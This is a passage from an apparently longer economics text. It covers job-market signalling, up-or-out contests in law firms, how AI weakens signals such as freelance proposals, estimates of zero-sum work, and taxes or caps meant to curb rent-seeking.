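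The applicants can't easily agree to skip the course. If nobody took it and everyone earned 150, an employer could offer 200 to anyone who passed. The able would accept, since they would keep 160 after paying for it, and pay for the rest would fall to 100. Even if the course cost the able 60, leaving them with less than the 150 they earned before it existed, they would still take it. They would keep 140, whereas employers would assume that anyone who skipped it was worth 100.

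Whether the course is a waste depends on what employers do with the information. If everyone does the same job as before, output doesn't change, and average income falls from 150 to 130 because half of the workers have each spent 40 on the course. But if employers can now give all workers jobs that suit them better, and each produces 30 more, the able earn 230 and keep 190 after paying for the course. The others earn 130 and still have no reason to take the course, which would leave them with 110.

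| | Able | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Signal, same jobs | 160 | 100 | 130 |
| Signal, better-suited jobs | 190 | 130 | 160 |

With these numbers, sorting has to add more than 20 per worker to cover the cost of the signal. Even then, less able workers can be worse off than if employers knew nothing about anyone's ability.

### The rat race in law firms

In 1976 the economist George Akerlof applied similar reasoning to working hours and called the result a "rat race". Suppose a keen worker would choose to work 50 hours a week and a less keen one 40 if employers could tell them apart. If 50 hours were enough to win the better job, the less keen would work 50 too. An employer may therefore have to ask for 60, which the less keen are unwilling to work. The keen workers get the better job but work ten hours more than they would like.

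Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for such a race in large American law firms. These firms hire junior lawyers, called associates, for a fixed number of years. Under a system known as "up or out", the firms then either dismiss associates or make them partners, who own the firm and share its profits.

Profit-sharing gives partners a reason to care how hard their colleagues like to work. If ten partners share profits equally and one skips a day of work that would have brought in $5,000, she loses $500 and the other nine lose $4,500 between them. Partners would therefore rather promote someone who works hard even when most of the reward goes to others. Only the associates know how much they mind long hours, so partners look at how many hours each associate has worked.

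Landers and colleagues surveyed lawyers at two large firms in big Northeastern cities. Partners said that the quality of an associate's work mattered most for promotion, followed by willingness to work hard. Bleakley (1997), in *Observations*, points out that quality is hard to compare, because no partner knows every associate's work well and groups within the firm campaign for their favourites. Everyone can compare hours, and about a third of the partners saw them as a very important sign of quality. Associates thought hours mattered most for promotion.

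Rosenthal and Strange (2006) report in *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* that the lawyers wanted to work fewer hours even if it meant earning less. This is unusual. Lang and Kahn (2001), in *Hours Constraints*, compared five American surveys from 1966 to 1995, and in every one more workers wanted longer hours and more pay than wanted shorter hours and less pay. In 1995, 26 percent wanted more and 14 percent wanted less. Those who wanted to work less tended to be better educated and better paid, which fits the idea that hours serve as a signal mainly in professions like law.

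Later surveys also suggest that many associates would give up pay to work less. In 2007, 84.2 percent of the 2,377 associates who answered a survey for ABA Journal's *The Ultimate Time-Money Trade-off* said they would accept less pay for fewer billable hours, the hours a firm charges to clients. The survey was unscientific, and overworked associates may have been the most likely to answer. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reported in 2024 that more than half of the youngest associates in another survey would make the same trade.

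People don't always act on such answers. In 1984 New York State began letting its employees cut their hours and pay by 5 to 30 percent, and no more than 2 percent of those eligible ever took part. But Lang and Kahn mention a public defender's office where about 16 percent of the lawyers took three months off each year for a quarter less pay. Neither example shows what associates would do, because an associate who asks for shorter hours may look less keen than the others. Many associates may want everyone's hours to fall together, which would leave their chances of promotion unchanged.

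A firm that shortens hours on its own risks attracting the applicants who least like to work. Lathrop GPM, an American firm, instead created two routes to partnership in 2022. BenefitsPRO (2023) reports that associates can choose to bill 1,600 hours a year or 1,900, with lower pay for the shorter hours. This lets associates trade pay for time, as they say they want to, but their choice also reveals who is willing to work more. The race will slow down only if partners don't hold the shorter hours against associates when deciding on promotions.

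Data on whole cities also suggest that rivalry lengthens hours. Rosenthal and Strange used the 1990 US census to compare New York, Chicago and Los Angeles with three smaller cities nearby. Male lawyers and judges in their thirties worked 50.3 hours a week in the large cities and 48.3 in the smaller ones, while those in their forties worked about the same in both. The gap may arise because large cities attract hard workers or make people more productive. But Rosenthal and Strange also found that, across all the professions, having many rivals nearby was associated with shorter hours where there was nothing to gain by getting ahead, while in the largest cities, where advancement paid well, it added at least a standard working week per year to the hours of young professionals.

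### Why firms pay for rank

Young professionals may also work long hours because the person who produces the most gets promoted. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that a firm can get people to work hard by rewarding their rank instead of their output. It is often easier to tell which of two associates did better than to measure what each contributed. Ranking also removes the effect of luck that everybody shares, such as a recession in which all associates bring in less work.

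Awarding a prize for rank can also make a firm's promises more believable. A firm that has promised a bonus for good work could save money by claiming that the work was poor. If it has to promote or dismiss every associate, making that claim falsely means dismissing someone valuable. Charles Kahn and Gur Huberman proposed this explanation of up-or-out rules in 1988.

Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, tested whether competing for a prize makes people work longer. They hired students for $25 each to try out a tablet program for a professor. The students sat four to a room and had to work for ten minutes, but could stay for up to 40. In some rooms, the student who produced the most received another $30. In those rooms, 55 percent of students worked the full 40 minutes, compared with 7 percent in the rooms without a prize.

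The prize raised the cost of a room from $100 to $130, but total effort rose by more than 80 percent, so the professor paid over 30 percent less for each unit of work. The students had no career with the professor, so they weren't signalling their future usefulness. The extra effort of equally good contestants cancels out, like the work of two opposing lawyers, but the professor still gets more testing done.

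A prize of $15 worked about as well, and so did paying students for each unit of output. Firms therefore have the most reason to reward rank where they can't measure output. Men worked longer than women only when the prize was $30. If the same happens in careers with large prizes, contests may keep some able women from the top jobs.

The main danger of paying people by rank is sabotage, since they can move up by making a rival's work worse. Suppose an associate has a file that would save a colleague five hours. Keeping it to herself helps her rank as much as working five more hours would, and is less tiring, but the firm and its client lose the five hours. Refusing to help is the mildest form of sabotage. A 1998 study of Australian workers by Robert Drago and a co-author found that workers helped each other less where promotion depended heavily on individual performance.

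A smaller prize reduces the temptation and usually reduces effort as well, though the students worked about as hard for $15 as for $30. A partnership may be worth millions, so it isn't clear that law firms could halve the reward with so little effect on effort.

People may also overwork when they don't know how able they are. Bengt Holmström showed this in a 1999 model in which employers judge young workers by their output, which depends on effort and ability. Employers expect young workers to work hard and allow for it, so the effort doesn't make them seem more able, but anyone who worked less would seem less able than they are. The manager in Powell's model slants his report for the same reason.

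### What long hours may be good for

Long hours can be useful even if associates dislike them. Some clients need a lawyer who knows their business and is available at any time, and two lawyers who each work half as long may not be able to replace that person. The economist Claudia Goldin has argued that such jobs reward long hours for this reason. Associates who handle more cases may also become better lawyers sooner.

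Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer another defence of long hours. In their model, neither the firm nor the associates know at first who would make a good partner, and both find out from how the associates handle their work. Taking on more cases gives an associate more chances to show talent.

Suppose ten of a firm's hundred associates have the talent to be good partners, and each case gives a talented associate a one in five chance of showing it. After three cases each, the firm will have found, on average, about five of the ten, and after six cases about seven. If good partners are worth far more than competent lawyers, finding two more may justify doubling the workload. The firm also gains by dismissing associates who have shown no sign of talent, because their replacements may have it. This would explain why long hours and up-or-out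 rules so often occur together.

Barlevy and Neal support their account with data on American lawyers. Those who leave private practice or give up on partnership after about ten years work considerably fewer hours, even though their hourly pay often rises, which would normally be expected to keep their hours up. Barlevy and Neal conclude that these lawyers had worked longer hours because they were being evaluated, and cut back once the evaluation ended. However, a rat race could produce the same pattern, since lawyers would also have less reason to work long hours once they stopped competing for partnership.

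A limit on hours would have different effects under the two explanations. If associates already know how keen they are and work long hours only to prove it, a limit might save them much of that effort. In Barlevy and Neal's model, a limit would also save effort, but firms would find fewer good partners and serve their clients less well.

The rule that failed candidates must leave may stem from lawyers' knowledge of their clients and have little to do with signals or talent. Rebitzer and Taylor (2006), in *When Knowledge is an Asset*, note that firms often spend heavily to recruit lawyers, then dismiss them while admitting they are able. They argue that a law firm's most valuable asset is its lawyers' knowledge of particular clients. The firm can't own this knowledge, and lawyers who leave can take clients with them.

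Suppose ten partners share a profit of $10 million from one large client. An eleventh lawyer would add $800,000 a year, much more than the $300,000 she could earn elsewhere. But making her an equal partner would cut each existing partner's income from $1 million to about $982,000. If the firm admitted her anyway, the original ten could leave with the client and start again without her. Keeping her as an employee is also risky, because once she knows the client well enough, she can threaten to leave and take it with her. So the partners let her go. On this account, the contest for partnership results partly from how the firm keeps its clients, and it would continue even if partners knew exactly how hard everyone liked to work.

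### When AI makes the signal almost free

If AI halved the cost of the course in the earlier example, the able would pay 20 and the others 60. The others would now take it too, since 200 minus 60 is better than 100. Employers could restore the signal by demanding a course twice as long. But if AI could complete the whole course for the applicant in seconds, no length would be enough, and employers would go back to paying everyone 150. That would be a gain over the average of 130 if sorting had added nothing to output, but a loss from 160 if sorting had put people in better-suited jobs.

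Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a market where this may have happened. On Freelancer.com, employers post small one-off jobs, and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert looked at coding jobs, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the particular job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. The records also showed who had used an AI proposal-writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023.

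Before language models were widely used, employers valued tailored proposals. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring, roughly the difference between an average proposal and one in the top sixth, improved the freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring was a useful signal because freelancers who spent more time on their proposals tended to score higher and were more likely to complete the job successfully.

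Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less effort. A high score also no longer predicted that the person hired would finish the job.

These comparisons show that proposals lost most of their value as a signal, but they don't measure the harm this did, because AI may also have changed freelancers' productivity and the jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models. In their model, as in Spence's theory, able freelancers find it easier to write a good proposal. They then calculated what would happen if proposals carried no information and employers had to rely on bids and visible details such as a freelancer's reputation on the site.

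| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Share of jobs for which someone is hired | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' gains, after their costs | −4% |
| Employers' gains | less than +1% |
| Combined gains | −1% |

The most able applicants tend to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they have better-paid work available, so they lose out when applicants compete only on price. If the most able were always the cheapest, employers could accept the lowest bid and would need no signal of ability.

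Employers come out about even, although they care a great deal about ability. They value a freelancer who is better than 80 percent of the others at $97 more than one who is better than only 20 percent. But when employers can't use proposals to tell freelancers apart, freelancers have to underbid each other, and the lower prices make up for the poorer work.

The combined loss is only 1 percent, partly because freelancers no longer spend time on proposals and partly because the people hired have lower costs. This implies that before AI, the market used a lot of resources to produce information worth slightly more than those resources. Although the total loss is small, there is a large shift from able freelancers to less able ones. Over time, that could discourage people from becoming good at the work, an effect the model doesn't include.

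These figures come from a simulation in which the signal disappears completely and employers find nothing to replace it. Small coding jobs for strangers are also an extreme case. An employer filling a permanent post can interview applicants and call their previous employers, so less informative cover letters should do less damage.

### Tests that AI can't take for the candidate

AI could also improve a signal if it helped able applicants more than others. If it cut the cost of the course from 40 to 10 for able applicants but only from 120 to 110 for the rest, still only the able would take it. They would keep 190 instead of 160, and the average income would rise from 130 to 145.

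Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, work out when a test of skill can survive AI. In their model, a candidate's expected score is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

The first part of the score comes from creative effort, such as deciding how to approach a problem, and rises faster with effort for candidates of higher ability. The second part comes from routine effort, such as writing standard code, and depends on how capable AI is, but not on the candidate's ability. As AI improves, routine effort earns more points. Once it earns enough, all candidates put all their effort into the routine part, and the score no longer indicates ability. If the test gives enough weight to the creative part, candidates of higher ability still score higher.

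Competition makes this worse. Qiu and colleagues find that weaker candidates do more routine work when they have rivals than they would alone, because it is their easiest way to catch up. A bigger gap between the top reward and the rest increases creative effort. A firm worried about sabotage should narrow that gap, but applicants who sit a test separately have little chance to sabotage one another.

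The model's evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Better contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker contestants but about the same number of routine techniques, and they scored roughly 4 percent higher. All of these contests took place before ChatGPT, so the data show that tests worked when AI was weak but don't show the collapse that the model predicts for strong AI.

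It is also hard to predict which tasks will remain creative in this sense. Qiu and colleagues point out that drafting standard text and summarising documents needed a person until language models could do both. An employer who designs a test around what AI can't do now may need a new one next year.

Technology companies and law firms have increasingly replaced take-home assignments with supervised live tests. Google is trying out interviews in which software engineers fix faulty code with an AI assistant. The interviewers judge how well candidates instruct the assistant and check its answers, so a candidate gains little by using AI secretly.

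Recommendations may become more important, at least from people who have watched the applicant work. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models the market for research assistants who work for professors at low pay in the hope of a strong letter for a PhD application. If 200 applicants with excellent records compete for 100 places, each has an even chance. If AI helps 400 reach the same standard, the chance falls to one in four, although everyone has become more productive. Professors also find it harder to judge how much thought an assistant put into a polished piece of routine work. Wang expects honest letters to rely more on original work that the professor has seen develop, and suggests short oral exams and attempts to replicate some of the applicant's results.

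Academic publishing had a similar race long before ChatGPT. Wang cites work by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna showing that submissions to the five leading economics journals almost doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of published articles fell and the share accepted dropped from about 15 to 6 percent. The average article became nearly three times as long, partly because referees asked for more and more checks. Some of those checks must have caught mistakes, but the added pages couldn't create more space in the journals.

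Live tests and oral exams shift some of the work from applicants to employers. A hundred applicants can do a take-home assignment without taking up much of the employer's time. If each instead needs an hour with an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour, the employer spends $10,000. Most employers will therefore test only a shortlist, which they have to choose some other way. On Freelancer.com, reputation and other visible details accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated, so a shortlist based on them would leave out many of the best people.

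## What offsetting work costs the whole economy, and whether taxes can reduce it

When an engineer spends an hour testing a job applicant, the cost to the employer is the engineer's pay, but the cost to the economy is whatever the engineer would otherwise have produced. The same is true of all offsetting work, so its total cost is hard to estimate without knowing what millions of people would produce in other jobs.

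### Why wages are not the cost

Suppose a company pays a lawyer $100,000 a year to offset the work of a rival company's lawyer. The company has $100,000 less and the lawyer has $100,000 more, so the payment is a transfer. Society loses the value the lawyer's year would have had in its next best use.

| Without this job, the lawyer would | Cost to society |
|---|---|
| Do research that pays $80,000 and is worth $150,000 to everyone together | $150,000 |
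| Draft contracts that pay $80,000 and are worth $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Take the year off, and value the free time at $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Look for work without finding any, and value the free time at $10,000 | $10,000 |

Offsetting work can cost the economy more than the workers' salaries, because the work they would otherwise do may also benefit people who don't pay for it. The cost is lowest when they would otherwise be unemployed, so abolishing offsetting jobs in a recession would save little until the people who held them found other work. New Jersey's towns and unions may have spent $8.4 million on opposing lawyers, but that figure equals the waste only if the lawyers would otherwise have done work worth exactly their fees.

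National accounts don't separate offsetting work from other work. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces for final users. If two drug companies each hire ten more representatives and neither sells more as a result, the companies' wage bills rise and their profits fall by the same amount. GDP stays the same if the representatives had been unemployed, and falls by whatever they used to produce if they had been working. But if a divorcing couple hires two lawyers, statisticians count both fees as consumption, which is part of GDP. They also value most public services at cost, so a town that hires a lawyer to argue with its police union adds to measured GDP.

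Statisticians classify work by industry and occupation, which doesn't separate offsetting work from other work. The same law firm, for example, may draft contracts and fight lawsuits. To separate out offsetting work, statisticians would need to know its effect on who wins.

### Counting jobs

In *We're living in the age of the zero-sum economy*, Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, gave examples of what he called "zero-sum" work: cyber criminals and the experts who fight them, tax accountants and revenue officials, lawyers, much of financial trading, brand advertising and rival think tanks. He also included teachers who help their pupils get better grades than other pupils. He called such work zero-sum because more skill and effort on one side can't increase human welfare, given the skill and effort on the other.

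Turner didn't claim to know how many people do this work. As a sign of its growth, he noted that finance and business services had risen from 15 to 18 percent of US jobs in twenty years. He also cited a calculation by the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini that management and administration made up 17.6 percent of US jobs and 30 percent of pay. Turner thought these jobs were likely to involve a lot of zero-sum activity.

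But the 17.6 percent figure was meant to measure bureaucracy. Hamel and Zanini (2016), in *The $3 Trillion Prize for Busting Bureaucracy (and how to claim it)*, counted 18.5 million managers and supervisors in 2014, plus 5.3 million people in functions such as human resources, accounting and compliance. Their count includes a supermarket manager who plans the week's shifts, which no rival's manager undoes, but leaves out ordinary sales representatives.

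Hamel and Zanini also estimated how many of these jobs the country could do without. Their models were companies with very few managers, including a General Electric engine plant with one supervisor for more than 300 technicians. If the country had ten workers for each manager or administrator instead of 4.7, it would need 12.5 million fewer managers and administrators. They then added the time everyone else spends on internal rules, which was 16 percent of working hours in an Australian survey. According to the same survey, 12 to 24 percent of the rules were unnecessary or of little value, which would mean about 3.2 million wasted years of work annually in the United States. Hamel and Zanini suspected this was too low and assumed that half of the time was wasted, or 8.9 million years.

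In total, that is 21.4 million people. If each produced $141,000 a year in another job, GDP would rise by $3 trillion. However, $141,000 is average output per worker, and part of it comes from machines and buildings that the additional workers wouldn't bring. If each person instead added the average pay, which was about $67,000 by Hamel and Zanini's own figures, the gain would be $1.4 trillion. They reply that managers are better educated than most workers and might produce more than average. But they chose successful companies as their models, and other companies may not be able to copy them.

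*Humanocracy, Updated and Expanded* (Hamel and Zanini, 2025) raises the count to 29.1 million people, or 20 percent of the workforce, who were paid $3.1 trillion in 2023. The new count explicitly excludes legal staff, so it leaves out the people in New Jersey's arbitrations whose work most clearly cancelled out.

### Asking workers whether their jobs are useful

The anthropologist David Graeber argued that many people know their own jobs are pointless. According to Turner, Graeber estimated that up to 30 percent of all work is pointless. Graeber drew on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world.

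Larger surveys have found much lower figures. Robert Dur and Max van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019) used answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8 percent thought their jobs were socially useless and another 17 percent weren't sure, with no trend over time. Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell's *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"* (2022) found that the share of European employees who rarely or never felt they were doing useful work fell from 7.8 percent in 2005 to 4.8 percent in 2015. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were worded, since a job can be useful without making a meaningful contribution to the world.

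The surveys are strong evidence against Graeber's claim about what workers believe, but weak evidence about offsetting work, because workers can overestimate or underestimate how useful their work is. Turner gives the example of a fundraiser who cares passionately about a charity and feels useful for winning it a larger share of donations, even if all the money would otherwise have gone to another charity with an equally passionate fundraiser. In the European data, refuse collectors and cleaners were more likely than lawyers to feel useless, although residents would notice within days if refuse collection stopped. Soffia and her co-authors found that bad management explains such feelings better than the nature of the job does.

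### Where talented people go

A payroll count also leaves out the effect of losing able people to offsetting work. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) argues that rent-seeking reduces income in three ways. It uses up labour, discourages production by taking part of what others produce, and attracts people who could have started companies or invented things. One of the paper's examples is the great chemist Lavoisier, whose main occupation was collecting taxes.

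In their model, the ablest entrepreneur determines how much technology improves each period, and everyone else then copies the improvement. Suppose the ablest person in the country could raise productivity by 3 percent a year but becomes a rent-seeker, and the ablest remaining entrepreneur raises it by 2 percent. After fifteen years, income is about 14 percent lower than it could have been, even if very few people have become rent-seekers.

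Murphy and colleagues tested the idea by comparing 91 countries. They measured talent going into rent-seeking by the share of college students studying law in 1970, and talent going into production by the share studying engineering. An engineering share 10 percentage points higher was associated with annual growth 0.5 percentage points higher from 1970 to 1985. A law share 10 points higher was associated with annual growth 0.3 points lower, but this could easily be due to chance.

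The results also change with the method. When Murphy and colleagues controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval, neither law nor engineering had a clear effect in the full sample. With the same controls, in the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, law had a significant negative effect and the positive effect of engineering just missed significance. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and had fewer coups, so engineering may partly be a sign of a well-run country. Lawyers' work also differs greatly between countries. The comparison gives some support to the idea that it matters where talent goes, but it can't show how much an additional lawyer reduces growth.

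### What each profession adds or takes

*Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015; final version 2017) is the most complete attempt to compare professions. It collects estimates of each profession's *externality*, which is how much its work adds to or takes from other people's incomes. The figures are for the United States in 2005.

| Profession | Share of US income | Effect on others, as a share of US income | Effect on others per dollar earned |
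|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |

If someone's work only offset a rival's or took money from others, the last column would show −$1, because everyone else would lose a dollar for each dollar the worker gained. The figure for finance is what we would see if a third of the work were of this kind and the rest were worth exactly what it paid, so by these estimates finance still adds to the economy overall.

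The finance estimate is the extra amount investors pay fund managers to try to beat the market, compared with what they would pay for a fund that follows it. Lockwood and colleagues count all of it as waste because share and bond prices have become no better at predicting company profits since 1960. The figure for research is what people would pay for the longer lives that medical research has given them. The figures for law and engineering come from Murphy and colleagues' comparison of countries, so they aren't independent evidence. Lockwood and colleagues call their use of that comparison "speculative at best".

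Lockwood and colleagues put several other professions at zero, in some cases only because they found no usable estimate. Sales is one of them, so the total leaves out any waste from rival sales forces. Law and finance together take 1.6 percent of income, or about $100 billion a year. Management is also put at zero, but other economists had argued that a large part of top managers' pay comes from rent-seeking. On that basis, Lockwood and colleagues calculated that management might take a further 7.7 percent, which would raise the total to almost $600 billion.

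### Why there is no grand total

Almost every occupation on these lists combines offsetting work with work that helps someone. A lawyer who sues a competitor one day may explain a safety rule to a client the next. Murphy and colleagues concede that they draw too sharp a line between productive work and rent-seeking, because a trader who profits at others' expense may also bring prices closer to their true value. Lockwood and colleagues suggest splitting occupations into tasks. In engineering, for example, designing a new product usually benefits others, while copying a competitor's product mainly takes its customers.

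The value of a task also depends on how much of it is already being done. The first few people doing it may be worth employing even if the rest are not, as with the rival divisions' analysts. An estimate for a whole occupation averages the two groups, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if the occupation shrank by a tenth.

The estimates also overlap, so adding them together would count some people's work two or three times. A bank's finance director, for example, is a manager in Hamel and Zanini's count, works in finance in Lockwood and colleagues' table, and may do some of the jobs on Turner's list.

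The figures for single industries also measure different things. New Jersey's $8.4 million is spending, the $942 million that Blue Cross insurers attribute to hospitals' coding software is mostly a transfer, and the roughly $5 billion a year from races between fast traders is the prize they compete for. If firms spend most of that prize trying to win it, counting both the prize and the spending would nearly double the estimated cost.

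### How a tax could reduce the waste

A *corrective tax* charges people for the harm their work does to others, so that they keep only what they add to the economy. If a trader earns $1 and costs other people 33 cents, he adds only 67 cents. A 33 percent tax leaves him with that 67 cents, so he will stop working when he values another hour of his time more than what the work would add. The government can use the revenue to lower other taxes.

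A government that could identify offsetting work would tax only that work. An ordinary income tax also falls on doctors and inventors, so the government has to weigh two effects when setting it. Lockwood and colleagues explain these effects with a simplified economy in which talented people choose between well-paid professions (finance and law) and worse-paid ones (research, teaching and engineering).

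Suppose one of these people could earn $470,000 in the first group or $100,000 in the second. On the paper's averages, her work would cost other people about $113,000 in the first group and benefit them by $267,000 in the second. Moving from the first group to the second would therefore make others $380,000 better off and cut her own pay by $370,000. A tax that made her account for this effect on others would have to take 103 percent of the additional $370,000 she could earn in the first group.

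But income tax also affects how long people work in their chosen profession. Among the highest earners in the example, the good done by the few researchers and teachers outweighs the harm done by the many financiers and lawyers. If nobody could change profession, it would be best to subsidise top incomes by 17 percent to encourage longer hours. When the effects on both choice of profession and hours are counted, the best top tax rate in the simplified economy is 24 percent.

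In the full model, with eleven skilled professions, the best tax rate on income above $1 million is 37 percent, close to the actual US rate, and the best rates below $100,000 are slightly negative. These rates don't depend on any wish to help the poor. Compared with having no income tax, they raise welfare by only 1.2 percent and lower the share of skilled workers in finance only from 5.7 to 5.3 percent. People who leave a highly paid profession because of the tax may go into management or sales rather than research, and a general income tax can't direct them to a particular profession.

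Subsidising research directly works far better in the model. Welfare rises by 37 percent or almost doubles, depending on the assumptions. In the 37 percent case, nearly half of all skilled workers become researchers, a change so large that the estimates may no longer apply. The direction of the welfare change is more believable than its size, and it suggests that governments may gain more by attracting talent to useful work than by taxing offsetting work.

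The best income tax also depends on very uncertain numbers. The top rate falls to 24 percent if the benefit from research is much smaller, and rises to 60 percent if management takes 7.7 percent of income. It is only about 12 percent if the best financiers are especially good at finance and so would lose a lot by leaving it.

### When some rent-seekers leave, others gain

Taxing rent-seekers can also make rent-seeking more attractive to those who remain. In the standard contest, if one of three rivals drops out, the expected profit of each of the other two rises from a ninth of the prize to a quarter.

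Rothschild and Scheuer work out what this means for taxes in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* (2015, final version 2016). Suppose rent-seekers share a fixed pot of $1 million, and anyone can earn $100,000 in productive work instead. Ten people will go after the pot, because each then gets $100,000, the same as in productive work. A 40 percent tax on all income leaves people in both groups with $60,000 each, so there are still ten rent-seekers. If five of them left, the other five would each get $200,000 before tax and $120,000 after it, so others would soon take the empty places.

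A 40 percent tax on the pot alone would leave $600,000 to share, enough to keep only six people. The other four would go back to productive work and produce $400,000 a year. However, the two kinds of income are often hard to tell apart. Rothschild and Scheuer point out that even with a single lawyer's work, a costly trial may be the only way to find out which part was useful.

More generally, their result depends on who bears the harm. In their model, the correct tax on rent-seeking income alone would be

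t = b + a(1 − s)/s

where s is the share of all income that comes from rent-seeking. When rent-seeking effort rises by 1 percent, the return to an hour of rent-seeking falls by b percent and the return to an hour of productive work falls by a percent. With a fixed pot, b is 1 and a is 0, so t is 100 percent, because another hour of effort adds nothing. If a tenth of all income came from the pot, one might expect the best general income tax to be a tenth of that, or 10 percent. Rothschild and Scheuer prove that it is lower, because less competition for the pot draws people back to it. If people can switch easily enough, the best corrective rate is zero.

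The opposite happens if rent-seeking mainly hurts productive workers. Driving out rent-seekers then raises pay for productive work, more people move into it, and the best tax is higher than the simple calculation suggests. So a government would need to know whether fast traders, for example, mostly take profits from each other or from ordinary investors. The answer changes the top tax rate in Lockwood and colleagues' model, though not drastically, from 37 to about 28 percent if people in finance harm only each other.

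In an earlier version (2011) of Rothschild and Scheuer's paper, top tax rates could remain modest even if every high earner was an unproductive rent-seeker, because those already competing for the rents keep returns low and so discourage others from joining. This is an argument against relying on income tax, but not against rules that reduce the rents or remove the reward for pursuing them, such as batch auctions for shares.

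### How a spending limit can increase spending

Instead of taxing a contest, a government can cap each side's spending. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, show that this can backfire when the rivals are unequal. Suppose two companies lobby for a contract worth $400,000 to one and $100,000 to the other, and the bigger spender always wins. The paper's formulas give the following results.

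| Limit for each company | Total spending | Chance that the company that values the contract more wins it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $62,500 | 87.5% |
| $60,000 | $62,500 | 87.5% |
| $45,000 | $90,000 | 50% |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% |

Without a limit, the stronger company can always outspend the weaker one. The weaker company therefore spends nothing three quarters of the time, so the stronger company can spend less too. Under a $45,000 limit, the weaker company can match the stronger one and have an even chance of winning, so both spend the full amount. In this example, any limit between $31,250 and $50,000 raises total spending, and any limit below $50,000 gives the contract to the wrong company half the time.

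If both companies valued the contract equally, no cap could raise their total spending. So a cap is safest between well-matched rivals, such as two law firms of similar size, and riskiest where one side would otherwise have given up.

The theory assumes nobody can get around the limit. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, mention the University of Oregon, which followed strict rules for recruiting student athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. They prove that if both sides can exceed a cap at the same additional cost, direct spending falls but the total, including the cost of evasion, stays the same. In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) show that the total can still rise if the cap constrains the stronger side more. A limit on headcount might have this effect if one company relied mostly on people and its weaker rival mostly on software.

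Limits can also attract new rivals. Drazen, Limão and Stratmann, in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, found that US states had more political action committees, which collect money for candidates, after limiting how much these committees could donate. Very strict limits reduced the number of committees, but most states' limits weren't that strict. The ban on cigarette commercials didn't have this problem, because it applied to a whole kind of advertising rather than to the amount each company spent.

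### What AI could do to the number of these jobs

AI could change how many people do offsetting work, how much rivals spend on it, or both. In the earlier example, two divisions each employed four analysts, at $100,000 per analyst, to compete for a $1.6 million budget. The effect of a tool that doubles an analyst's output depends on the contest's rules and on who else joins the contest.

| | Analysts | Total spending |
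|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 8 | $800,000 |
| Head office limits the amount of analysis | 4 | $400,000 |
| No limit | 8 | $800,000 |
| No limit, and half of the money goes on software | 4 | $800,000 |
| No limit, and a third division joins in | about 11 | about $1,070,000 |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of analysts, but the company saves money only in the second. A fall in employment therefore doesn't prove that waste has fallen, since rivals may instead be buying computing power to use against each other. If the people they no longer employ find useful work and the software costs little to produce, society still gains, and the software company receives much of what used to be wages.

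Some evidence supports the last two cases, but little supports the second. Chatbots seem to have brought new litigants into US federal courts, and automation doesn't seem to have made disputes between hospitals and insurers cheaper overall. Nobody has counted how many coders, reviewers or litigators either change has added or removed.

Turner expected automation to increase the share of people in zero-sum jobs. He argued that as fewer workers can produce all the goods people want, more will compete over brands, taxes and assets, until "almost all human work" might be zero-sum. He was writing in 2018, mainly about factories, shops and information processing. AI can now also draft lawsuits and advertisements, so people replaced by machines in production may not find offsetting jobs.

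*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a race in which firms compete by cutting staff instead of adding them. Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI system that does the same task costs $80. A firm saves $20 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are ten equal firms and only one automates, that firm loses just $3.50 of those sales and comes out $16.50 ahead. But if all ten automate, each loses $35 in sales for every $20 it saves. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, with the waste coming from too few employees.

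In this model, retraining and giving workers shares in the firm reduce the problem, while a universal basic income and taxes on profits don't change the incentive to automate. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose ($31.50 in the example), removes the problem completely. The result depends on how much displaced workers cut their spending, and it assumes that nothing makes up for the lost demand. Outside the model, lower interest rates or government spending might replace some of it. The result is also theoretical. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite recent layoffs as a reason to take the model seriously, not to test it.

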